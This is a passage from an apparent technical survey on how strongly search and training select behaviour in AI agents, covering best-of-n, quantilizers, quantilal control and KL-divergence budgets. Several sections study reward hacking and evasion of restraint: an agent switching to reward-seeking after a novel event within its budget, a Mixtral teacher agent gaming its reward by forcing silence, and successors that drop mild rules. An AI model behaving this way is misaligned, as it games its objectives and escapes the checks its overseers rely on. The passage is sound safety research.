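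### Steps against whole responses at equal compute

Chen and colleagues built a search with an adjustable interval between checks. At each check, a process reward model scores the partial solutions and the search keeps the best few. Each of these continues for some steps without selection, then branches into several alternatives for the next step, which the reward model then scores. Checking after every step gives ordinary beam search, and checking only at the end corresponds to best-of-n.

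The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a small process reward model. The first three methods used nearly equal compute. The method in the "separate searches" column divides the candidates into groups and runs an independent beam search in each. The researchers chose the tuned interval between checks using 250 other problems.

| Candidates | Best-of-n | Beam search | Separate searches | Tuned interval | Compute for tuned interval, relative to beam search |
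|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 90.1 | 51% |
| 128 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 90.1 | 51% |
| 256 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 90.4 | 59% |

Step-level beam search was between 0.6 points worse and 1.9 points better than best-of-n. Running separate beam searches instead of a single one helped at every budget, probably because the candidates kept by a single search can all share one early step. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also reports that separate searches do better on easy and medium problems when the budget is large.

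Spacing out the checks helped most. It saves compute because only the surviving solutions continue between checks. With four alternatives at each branch point, a search that checks every third step generates two steps for every step it keeps, instead of four. It also makes a third as many selections, so it probably optimizes less, although the experiment did not measure divergence.

The best interval between checks depends on the models and the compute budget. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best on MATH500 with a check every three steps, while the weaker Llama-3.2-3B did best with a check at every step. Longer intervals worked better with larger budgets. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a theoretical analysis, instead predicts that more compute should go into finer checks. It assumes that finer checks are more accurate, which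 may not be true when a reward model judges fragments of an argument.

Other comparisons are less favourable to selecting by steps. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that searches guided by a process reward model were no more accurate than best-of-n, although they generated many more tokens. The scores became less reliable as the reasoning got longer, and searches that relied on every intermediate score did significantly worse than best-of-n. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), a beam search guided by step scores solved 66.4% of MATH500 with Phi-3.5-mini and a budget of 64, only slightly more than best-of-n at 65.8%. Adding a penalty to the same step scores raised the result to 70.2%. The scores could therefore guide a better search, which suggests that the plain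 search followed their errors too closely.

Puri and colleagues, by contrast, found that beam search scored 7 points higher than best-of-n on the same benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage of selecting steps therefore seems to depend on the generator, the reward model and the search rule. Selecting whole responses can also lead to over-optimization, as when accuracy fell at best-of-512 in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

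*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), from a team at the phone maker OPPO, provides the main comparison for agents that use tools. An agent based on GPT-4.1 attempted the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, which require searching the web and working with files. A language model judged the candidates by comparing them side by side. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | All tasks | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 (hardest) |
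|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 55.8 | 66.0 | 58.1 | 26.9 |
| Best of 4 complete runs | 63.0 | 77.4 | 64.0 | 30.8 |
| Best of 4 at every step | 58.8 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 38.5 |
| Beam search | 57.0 | 69.8 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Selecting among complete runs was best overall, and it stayed ahead (59.4% against 56.4%) when the judge scored each candidate separately. Step-wise selection did better on the hardest level, but by only two tasks out of 26. Separate searches, which helped in mathematics, did no better here than a single run. The two kinds of best-of-4 used only roughly equal compute. Both generate about four candidates for each step of the final run, but step-wise selection also calls the judge at every step. They also differed in optimization strength, which for a run of ten steps is bounded by 6.4 nats with step-wise selection and 0.64 nats with selection among complete runs.

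### Stating how strong the selection is

"Best of 4" can thus mean a divergence bound of 0.64 or 63.6 nats for the same 1,000 tokens, depending on the unit of selection. To make the setting meaningful, a practitioner has to report the unit, the average number of units in a response, and the total divergence. The description of the unit should include the rule for where it ends, since a change of layout can triple the number of selections. The average should be taken over responses produced with selection, because selection can change their length.

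The total divergence of a token-level tilt is easy to estimate from sampled responses because the token probabilities are known. In blockwise best-of-K, the probability that a given block is selected is usually unknown, so the practical option is to report the upper bound on the divergence and label it as a bound. The formula for that bound does not cover beam search, which keeps several candidates at a time.

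Shortening the blocks from 100 tokens to 10 raises the bound for 1,000 tokens from 6.4 nats to 19.3, even if K is reduced from 4 to 2, because there are now 100 choices instead of 10. Keeping the bound at 6.4 nats would require choosing between two candidates at only 33 of the 100 blocks and accepting the first draft of the other 67.

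## Do the safety guarantees of quantilizers survive repetition?

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how much more likely any option can become, which gives a guarantee about harm for one random choice. When an agent makes a hundred choices, how much protection remains depends on whether it quantilizes single actions or whole runs, and on whether harm comes from single actions or combinations of them.

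### The guarantee for one choice

The bound on expected harm has a short proof. Let D be the trusted distribution, for example a model that imitates careful people, and let Q be the quantilizer's distribution. Every action a has a cost c(a) that is zero or positive. Nobody needs to know these costs. Since Q(a) is at most D(a)/q for every action,

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

The expected cost reaches this limit if all the harmful actions are in the top fraction q.

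MIRI adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep costs low in this sense. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, a cost concentrated on that action breaks the guarantee. The highest-reward strategy within this limit makes the top-ranked actions 1/q times as likely and drops the rest, as a quantilizer does.

The proof fails if costs can be negative, that is, if actions can have benefits that the score leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the stated reward and a hidden reward, and assumes that the hidden reward averages at least −k under the trusted distribution. If no action has a hidden reward above c, the quantilizer's average hidden reward is at least

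−k/q − c · (1 − q)/q.

With k = 1 and q = 0.1, this is −10 if c = 0 but −19 if c = 1. The guarantee gets weaker because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the trusted average, and the quantilizer may lose the benefits while making the harms ten times as likely. If the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee. If only hidden losses have a limit, either imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than the quantilizers in between.

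### Ten actions that are harmful only together

Suppose an agent has to free disk space on ten servers, each of which holds a copy of the same backup. The trusted policy deletes each copy with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The score is the amount of free space, so deletion always ranks first. Losing one copy does a little harm, because someone has to replace it, but losing all ten destroys the data.

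| | Trusted policy | Whole runs quantilized, q = 0.1 | Each action quantilized, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of copies lost | 1 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Probability of losing all ten | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |

An agent that quantilizes each action samples from the top tenth of the options at each server. Deletion makes up exactly that tenth, so the agent always deletes. The expected cost of replacing single copies rises tenfold, which is still within the 1/q limit, but the probability of losing the data rises by a factor of 10¹⁰.

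The first result holds for any number of independent steps. If each step's cost depends only on that step's action, the limit applies to each step separately, so the total cost is at most 1/q times the trusted total. If the cost depends on the whole combination of actions, only the run's density ratio limits it. The ratios of the steps multiply, so over T steps the factor can reach (1/q)^T. At q = 0.1, a harm that takes two particular actions can become 100 times as likely, and one that takes three can become 1,000 times as likely.

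A real administrator wouldn't treat the servers independently. After nine deletions, a careful one might delete the last copy only once in a thousand cases, and a quantilizer based on that administrator would then delete it at most 1% of the time. A trusted policy that reacts to what has already happened can stop a harmful sequence near its end. But this protection requires knowing how the trusted policy behaves after nine deletions, a situation it reaches about once in a billion runs. A model trained on records of administrators' work would have no examples of that situation and would have to extrapolate.

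### Spreading one guarantee over many steps

Making each choice milder restores the guarantee for arbitrary costs. If the fractions kept at the separate steps multiply to 0.1, no run can become more than ten times as likely. With ten servers, the agent would sample from the top 79% of the options each time. The probability of deletion at each server would be 12.6% instead of 10%, and the probability of losing all ten copies would be 10⁻⁹, the same as when quantilizing whole runs.

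In longer runs, this leaves little room for selection. The table uses the earlier example of 100 independent steps with normally distributed scores. Its last two columns show the maximum ratio of the agent's expected cost to the trusted policy's.

| The agent samples from | Rise in total score (standard deviations) | Limit if costs add up over steps | Limit for any cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of whole runs | 1.75 | 10 | 10 |
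| Top 97.7% at every step | 0.55 | 1.02 | 10 |
| Top 10% at every step | 17.5 | 10 | 10¹⁰⁰ |

If costs add up over steps, selecting at every step is better than selecting whole runs, because it has the same limit of 10 and raises the score ten times as much. If costs can depend on combinations, selecting at every step has practically no guarantee. A rule that is safe for every possible cost achieves little, so achieving a lot safely requires an assumption about the cost. MIRI reports that Taylor's paper shows ordinary quantilizers behaving poorly in repeated games, and the table shows two ways this can happen.

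Quantilizing whole runs also doesn't reduce the trusted policy's own risk, which accumulates over time. Suppose the trusted policy has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident each day. After about 105 days, the chance of at least one accident reaches 10%. At q = 0.1, the bound for the quantilizer is ten times that, or 100%, so it no longer rules anything out.

### A chain of 99th-percentile actions

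LessWrong's *Quantilization* page includes a May 2023 question from Alex Altair, who asked why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution, where the most extreme options are. One respondent accepted the idea for single choices, if disasters come mostly from actions around the 99.99th percentile and the 99th percentile is good enough for the task. But the respondent argued that this does not carry over to sequences, because a hundred 99th-percentile actions in a row are not a 99th-percentile policy. They soon lead to situations outside the trusted distribution, where the quantilizer's guarantee no longer applies.

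In the 100-step example, a run at the 99th percentile has a total score 2.3 standard deviations above the average. If every step is at the 99th percentile, the total is 23 standard deviations above the average, a level that the trusted policy reaches about once in 10¹¹⁹ runs. Cutting off the top 1% at every step does not prevent such a run, since none of its steps is in the top 1%.

The same answer objects that some tasks, such as curing cancer, require doing something people don't normally do. This objection also applies to quantilizing over whole runs. If the trusted policy succeeds with probability p, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most p/q. Suppose the trusted policy succeeds once in a billion runs and we want success half of the time. Then q can be at most 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the guarantee allows the expected cost to grow by a factor of at least 500 million. The bound treats rare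 good plans and rare bad plans alike, so an agent can't reliably do a task at which the trusted policy almost never succeeds and keep a strong guarantee of this kind.

According to the answer, moderate actions might still have some other benefit that we don't yet understand well. The additive case points to one. An agent that quantilizes each command never issues a command that the trusted policy would never issue in the same situation, and any other command is at most 1/q times as likely as under that policy. This protects against wiping a disk with one careless command, but it helps little if a hundred ordinary commands together produce something that nobody wanted.

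### Choosing once and keeping to the choice

An agent can act for a long time without selecting many times. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that moves among a fixed set of states, a few of which are corrupt, meaning they show a false reward. The agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one state at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, goes there and stays.

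Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have an observed reward of δ or more. If δ is 0.968, at least 3.2% of the states qualify, and at most 3.2% of those are corrupt. An agent that picks a qualifying state at random therefore has at least a 96.8% chance of picking an uncorrupted one, with a true reward of at least 0.968. Its average true reward is at least about 0.94, so its average loss per step is at most about 0.06, however long it stays in that state. Under the same conditions, agents that seek the highest observed reward can lose nearly all the available reward.

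Choosing a new state from the same group at every step would give the same average reward. But over 100 choices, the chance of choosing a corrupt state at least once could be as high as 96%. That risk is serious if a single visit does permanent damage, though not if corrupt states only waste time. The original agent is not safe against permanent damage either, because it visits every state before it chooses.

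In another of the paper's examples, one action leads to an honest state with a true reward slightly below 1, and all the others lead to a single corrupt state, which shows a reward of 1 but is worth 0. With 100 actions, a soft-max rule, which weights each action by the exponential of its value, ends up in the corrupt state at least 99% of the time, because 99 of the actions lead there. An agent that picks at random between the two states ends up there only half the time. A quantilizer that ranked the 100 actions and sampled from the top half would always go to the corrupt state, so the improvement comes from choosing among states instead of actions.

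Carey also treats a whole policy as the thing to choose, and tested the idea on three tasks with flawed rewards.

| Task | Reward given to the agent | True performance | Recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

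Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate the runs with the highest given reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents exploited the flaw in all three tasks. The car, for instance, stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. The quantilizers did better than these agents in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation of all the runs, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was Video Pinball, the only task in which the hidden reward has an upper limit and the theory therefore offers a guarantee.

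These experiments provide more evidence about imitating good runs than about the 1/q limit. The networks choose one action at a time, so they can join the beginning of one recorded run to the end of another. In Hopper, the agent moves each joint by the average of the predicted movements. If half of the selected runs bend a joint forward and half bend it back, the agent holds it still, which none of those runs did. Carey acknowledges that the trained agents only approximate a quantilizer and may do worse than the guarantee allows.

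### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control, the subject of two April 2018 posts listed on LessWrong, lets an agent act many times while keeping a guarantee for the whole process. It applies to finite Markov decision processes, which are models with finitely many states and actions, where the current state and chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state.

Every state has a known reward R and an unknown, nonnegative penalty P. The cost assumption is that the trusted policy's average penalty over time is at most 1, where the average may give later times less weight. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes the worst-case value of average reward minus η times average penalty. A larger η makes the agent more cautious.

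Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, and Z_σ(s) the share for the trusted policy σ. In the worst case, the whole penalty is on the state whose share has grown by the largest factor. If the trusted policy spends 1% of its time there, the penalty can be as high as 100 without violating the assumption. The worst-case value of π is therefore

(average of R under π) − η · max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s).

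As in ordinary quantilization, the penalty term depends on the largest density ratio, but here the ratio is for time spent in a state rather than for an action or a run.

For example, suppose the trusted policy spends 90% of its time in a state with reward 0, 9% in a state with reward 1 and 1% in a state with reward 2, and let η = 0.1. The trusted policy has a worst-case value of 0.11 − 0.1 = 0.01. Always staying in the best state gives 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8. If the agent can divide its time freely, the best policy spends 10% of it in the best state and 90% in the middle one, for a value of 1.1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.1. This is the ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.1. In most environments the agent can't divide its time freely because it has to pass through some states to reach others, so simply taking the top fraction of something doesn't give the solution.

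Kosoy proved that the best quantilal policy can depend on only the time and the current state. If the weight of later times shrinks by a constant factor per step, it can depend on the current state alone. Both results also hold for the best policy for a known reward, which can be deterministic, whereas a quantilal policy generally has to randomize.

The algorithm uses linear programming, which minimizes or maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. Its unknowns are the value and the penalty of each state. For every state and action, a constraint requires the state's value to be at least its penalized reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Other constraints keep the penalties nonnegative and their trusted average at most 1. Minimizing the starting value under these constraints gives the worst-case value of the best policy. Computing this value and finding the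 policy take time polynomial in the size of the model, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

This approach can handle the backup example if the state records how many copies are left. Losing the data then means being in the state with no copies, and the guarantee limits the time spent there no matter how many deletions it takes to reach it. If the state recorded only which server the agent was working on, no penalty on states could represent the loss, so the guarantee would not cover it. The designer therefore has to know which facts about the past could matter, but does not need to know the penalties.

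For a language model agent, the safest choice would be to treat the entire text so far as the state. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens, far too many for an algorithm that lists every state. Kosoy's method also needs the transition probabilities in advance, and she left the case where the agent has to learn them to future work.

### Successors that do not quantilize

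A quantilizer that improves its own code or builds another agent has no special reason to pass on the rule that makes it mild. The quantilizer ranks options by score, and a successor that always picks the best option usually scores higher than one that picks at random from the top tenth.

MIRI answers part of this worry. If delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer will rarely do it, however high the action scores. Suppose the trusted policy would delegate once in a million decisions. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000, and over 1,000 decisions the chance that it ever delegates is at most 1%, compared with about 0.1% for the trusted policy. The cost guarantee for each decision also covers everything that a successor built by the quantilizer does later, since that is a consequence of the decision to build it.

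This answer works less well for software agents. Programmers often write code that searches for the highest-scoring option, so such code would not be bizarre output for a model that imitates them. If one in ten of the model's solutions to a scheduling problem contains such a search, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may choose that kind of solution every time. The handover can also happen through small edits, each common in ordinary programming. One edit might widen a search, and another replace a random choice with the best one. If the agent quantilizes each edit separately, the limits multiply, as they did for the ten backups.

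## Can a limit on total divergence restrain an agent over a long run?

Quantilizers limit how much more likely any single option can become. Training methods for language models more often limit or penalize the KL divergence from a base model. Because divergence adds up over steps, a designer has to decide whether to limit it per token or over the whole run. A limit of 0.05 nats per token allows about 13 nats in a 256-token conversation and 5,000 nats in a 100,000-token agent run.

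A fixed limit of 20 nats on total divergence averages 0.0002 nats per token over 100,000 tokens, but the agent can use all 20 at once. Making an event certain adds log(1/p) nats of divergence if the event has probability p under the base model, so 20 nats are enough to make an event with a probability of about one in 500 million certain.

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent can behave harmfully while staying within a limit on total divergence from the base model, because that model is only an imitation of the people we trust.

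### What an imitator cannot rule out

Training on human text makes the divergence of the trusted people from the base model small. This does not guarantee what safety requires, which is a small divergence of the agent from the trusted people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the base model, which otherwise matches them, gives it a probability of 0.001. The people's divergence from the base model is 0.001 nats. An agent that always takes the action has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the base model, but an infinite divergence from the people.

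The theorem of Cohen and colleagues uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction. It considers every program that could be producing the data, gives a program of n bits an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and updates the weights as data arrives. Nobody can compute it, but it is a model of an extremely careful and open-minded predictor. Here it has learned from the actions of trusted people and serves as the agent's base model. The argument has five steps:

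1. Take any program that predicts the people's actions, and an event E that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that copies the first until E happens, then searches for a plan with nearly the maximum reward and follows it. It needs Δ extra bits to describe E, the reward and a target level of reward, plus a fixed amount of code.
3. The second program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Until E happens, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes this ratio.
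4. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that now pursue reward.
5. An agent that follows the same plan is at most 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator to produce its actions. Its divergence for the rest of the run is at most Δ · ln 2 nats, however long the run is.

If Δ is 30 bits, the limit is 20.8 nats. (The published bound divides by log 2 where the proof supports multiplying by it. In nats, this makes the bound looser but still true.)

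A simpler example shows why the length of the run stops mattering. Suppose an imitator gives a weight of one in a million to the hypothesis that a person will say nothing from now on. The rest of its weight is on the hypothesis that each reply has a 10% chance of being empty, independently of the others. The table compares the total divergence of constant silence from this imitator and from a person who is silent 10% of the time.

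| Empty replies in a row | Cost against the imitator (nats) | Cost against the person (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 13.1 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 230 |

After about six empty replies, the imitator itself starts to expect silence, and further silence is almost free.

The agent can also imitate the base model, which adds no divergence, until a suitable event occurs, and then use its whole divergence allowance. Simple new events never run out, since even the step counter reaching one trillion is one. More training data covers some of them, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

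The theorem does not identify a safe budget. The fixed amount of code has no stated size, and the program must also contain the target reward multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the whole history. Even when rounded, this number takes roughly 30 bits if the history has a probability of 2^−1,000,000 and the target is accurate to a thousandth. Δ could therefore be well above 30 bits, and a tight budget might still prevent the switch. The harm also depends on a premise outside the theorem, that nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of how the reward is delivered.

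Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to the alternative they examined, total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With a limit of 0.01 on this distance, an agent could follow the highest-reward plan in 1% of its runs even if the trusted people would never follow it. A finite KL limit prevents the agent from doing anything that has zero probability under the base model.

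### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The accompanying experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model from before 2024. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation by adjusting Mixtral's token probabilities, and Mixtral itself wrote the student's replies. The agent's reward for each student reply was a sentiment classifier's score from 0 to 1, and an empty reply earned 0.5. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

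Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual constant penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to stop this kept the agent from learning at all. They then gave the agent a divergence budget for the whole episode. At each token, the agent chose what fraction of the remaining budget to use. The software mixed the adjusted distribution with Mixtral's own so that the divergence matched the chosen amount, drew a token, and deducted the log of the token's density ratio from the budget.

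With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early to switch to mutual silence, in which empty messages from the teacher led to empty replies from the student. It also changed from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it could not force silence but used almost the whole budget moving towards it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing pairs of transcripts, preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

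The researchers then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and retrained the agents with the same total budgets. With 20 nats, the average divergence per token halved from 0.078 to 0.039, but the share of empty replies rose. With 10 nats, that share stayed about the same. A longer episode leaves more of the conversation after the switch, so behaviour can change completely even when the average divergence per token is low. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise people who fine-tune language models to think about total divergence instead of divergence per token.

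The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. They consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 (e¹⁰) real teaching conversations would go this way, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. This fits the theorem, but language models also tend to fall into repetitive loops, so silence could add little divergence from Mixtral even without Bayesian caution.

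Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. The failure, silence, was also harmless. In the theorem, reward-seeking behaviour adds little divergence because a short program can search for reward. Silence is simple for other reasons, so the experiment did not test that step.

### Imitating only what is certain

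Their proposed remedy changes the base model instead of the budget. The pessimistic imitator, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose two models remain, and one assigns a probability of 0 to the person deleting a certain file while the other assigns 0.2. The imitator then deletes the file with probability 0, keeps it with probability 0.8, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

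If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person. The true model stays in a sufficiently inclusive set with high probability, and the chance of asking for help tends to zero over time.

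This closes the gap between the imitator and the person, but a budget still doesn't guarantee safety. With 20 nats, the agent could still do things that the trusted person does once in 500 million runs. The imitator is also intractable. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

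*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) applies a related idea to text generation. Its algorithm draws an output from one of k models and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign it, divided by the average of all k. With five models and s = 3, it never returns an output to which three of them assign zero probability. After a fixed number of rejections, it abstains. The algorithm needs only the models' output probabilities, but it offers little protection if all the models fail in the same way.

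In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan fails for tasks people cannot do themselves, a problem quantilizers also face. For example, we may be able to recognize a cure for malaria without knowing which intermediate steps are normal. Cohen and colleagues concede part of this, since they expect their approach to allow only moderately superhuman performance.

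*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model itself to give cautious scores. With these scores, removing the KL penalty raised the policy's win rate from 36.0% to 40.8%, although its divergence rose from 11.6 to 114 nats. With the ordinary reward model, the policy did much better with the penalty. A large divergence is therefore not harmful in itself, but the result depends on the cautious scores staying reliable far from the base model.

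Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, restrain an agent without a divergence limit. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that very negative rewards are possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. When its predicted value falls below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes control. They prove that the agent's own policy never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has done so, and that the agent learns to perform at least about as well as the best mentor at almost all steps. The simple new events that weaken a KL limit cause this agent to hand over control. However, the ideal agent, like Solomonoff induction, is not computable.

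### KL penalties in current training

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with KL regularization. Many published training recipes have since dropped it. Most of those that dropped it build on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, calls removing the KL term common practice and says that this allows freer updates without causing over-optimization or instability. *DeepTool* (2026) sets the KL coefficient to zero for a model that uses tools, and *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) trains its long-horizon experts without a KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed the term because the reference model did not fit in memory alongside the model being trained.

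The main argument for dropping the penalty, as in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), is that the penalty protects against errors in a learned reward model, which are absent when a program can check the answer. This argument is convincing for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but weaker for an agent whose tests check only part of what the user wants.

Other recipes keep a small penalty. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.01 for agents that take up to 30 steps. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) uses 0.03 and applies the penalty only to text the model writes, not to text that tools return. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty's strength by domain and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

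A penalty coefficient β implies a limit on total divergence. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty covers the summed divergence, a model that does at least as well on the objective as the unchanged base model diverges from it by at most 1/β. When β is 0.04, which *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives as a common value, the limit is 25 nats. When β is 0.01, it is 100 nats, five times the larger budget in the Mixtral experiment. The real limit can be looser, because many versions of GRPO divide rewards by their standard deviation within the group. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, this division makes the reward about ten times larger relative to the penalty.

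The limit also depends on how the training objective handles response length. DeepSeek-V3.2 averages both the reward term and the KL term over a response's tokens, which leaves their balance unchanged for responses of equal length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that some systems normalize the KL term by length. If they do not also normalize the reward, the limit becomes 1/β per token, and the total again grows with the response's length.

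Without a penalty, the objective does not distinguish between very different ways of succeeding. Suppose 1% of a base model's proofs are correct. Keeping only the correct proofs, in their original proportions, gives a perfect reward at a divergence of 4.6 nats. Always writing the same correct proof of 1,000 tokens also gives a perfect reward, but its divergence is 300 nats if the base model gives those tokens an average log-probability of −0.3. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as a way to choose among such solutions, since a very small β leads towards the first one.

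Most of these recipes also clip updates, but they measure the change from a recent version of the model. With the upper limit of 0.28 used in OpenClaw-RL and *Replay, Don't Resample*, a token can become about 28% more likely before clipping removes the gradient that would raise its probability further. Over 50 updates, this allows its probability to grow by a factor of about 230,000. Some KL penalties are also measured against a recent version. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed under sparse rewards without a KL penalty, but the penalty that prevented this was measured against the model's own latest snapshot. It kept training stable without keeping the model close to a trusted one.

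### A penalty in the loss is a local rule

Token penalties can still target the whole-response tilt, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, but GRPO usually puts the penalty into the loss for each token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this leaves out part of the gradient. An early token affects the later text and therefore the size of the later penalties, but the usual loss does not count those penalties against the early token.

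In the earlier example with the tokens *a* and *b*, the whole-response tilt at β = 0.5 begins with *a* 70% of the time. If the loss ignores the divergence after *a* when it adjusts the first token, but otherwise uses the exact next-token divergence and the plain reward, training settles at beginning with *a* 92% of the time. The total divergence is then 1.87 nats instead of 1.19. A local penalty can let a model drift further than a whole-response penalty with the same coefficient.

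Yao and colleagues add the log density ratios of all later tokens to each token's penalty. With the largest of three Qwen3 models, this gave the best results on all six mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2024, at least one of 16 attempts was correct for 63.9% of problems, compared with 51.3% under the usual penalty and 53.1% under none. The correction does not always help. The 4-billion-parameter model did better on AIME with the usual penalty (46.5% against 41.1% in 2024).

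Even a correctly summed penalty gives little information about which behaviour changes. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) considers a model that alternates between writing 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning and making a one-token decision to stop or try again. The penalty on the reasoning is about a hundred times larger than the penalty on the decision. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues similarly that, when the reward depends only on the final answer, the penalty favours changing the few answer tokens rather than the reasoning.

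A change of plan therefore can add little divergence if few tokens express it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the penalty mainly keeps sentences natural, and that a model could still write fluent paragraphs leading to the conclusion that it should cheat.

### Keeping the account while sampling

The theorem depends only on the agent's distribution, so a sampler that targets the whole-trajectory tilt has the same weakness as a trained agent if its base model assigns too much probability to simple behaviour in new situations.

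Unlike training, a token-level sampler can enforce a budget exactly, because it has both models' probabilities at every token. The Mixtral agent's software came close, but it limited the average log ratio of the next token, so an unlikely draw could exceed the remaining budget. A stricter sampler would keep every token's log ratio within the remaining budget. With a budget of b nats, no run could then become more than e^b times as likely, which gives the quantilizer's guarantee for any kind of cost. A budget of 2.3 nats corresponds to a factor of about ten.

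Limits on single steps are useful alongside a limit on the total. If a harmful switch takes one step and has a one-in-a-million probability, a total budget of 13.8 nats lets the agent make the switch certain. Choosing between two candidates at each step can at most double that probability, although this protects less against a switch spread over several steps.

A limit on divergence also helps only if the reference model is worth staying close to. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a final training stage that minimizes the final model's KL divergence from more than ten specialist models already optimized by reinforcement learning. Here the KL term passes the specialists' optimization on to the final model instead of limiting it. A budget of 5 nats for sampling from that model does not count any of these earlier changes. The log density ratios from training and sampling add up for any given run,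 so if training made a run e²⁵ times as likely as it was under the original base model, sampling can raise that to e³⁰.

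## What changes when an environment responds between the agent's steps?

When a coding agent runs a test, it chooses the command but not the result. Training and sampling can change only how the agent acts, but tilting whole trajectories toward higher reward also makes observations that lead to high reward more likely than they are in the real environment.

### A gamble under two tilts

Let p be the environment's probability for an observation. The probability of a run under the base model is

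π_ref(a₁) · p(o₁ | a₁) · π_ref(a₂ | a₁, o₁) · p(o₂ | a₁, o₁, a₂) · …

The trajectory tilt multiplies this product by exp(r/β) and renormalizes once, so it treats the agent's factors and the environment's factors alike.

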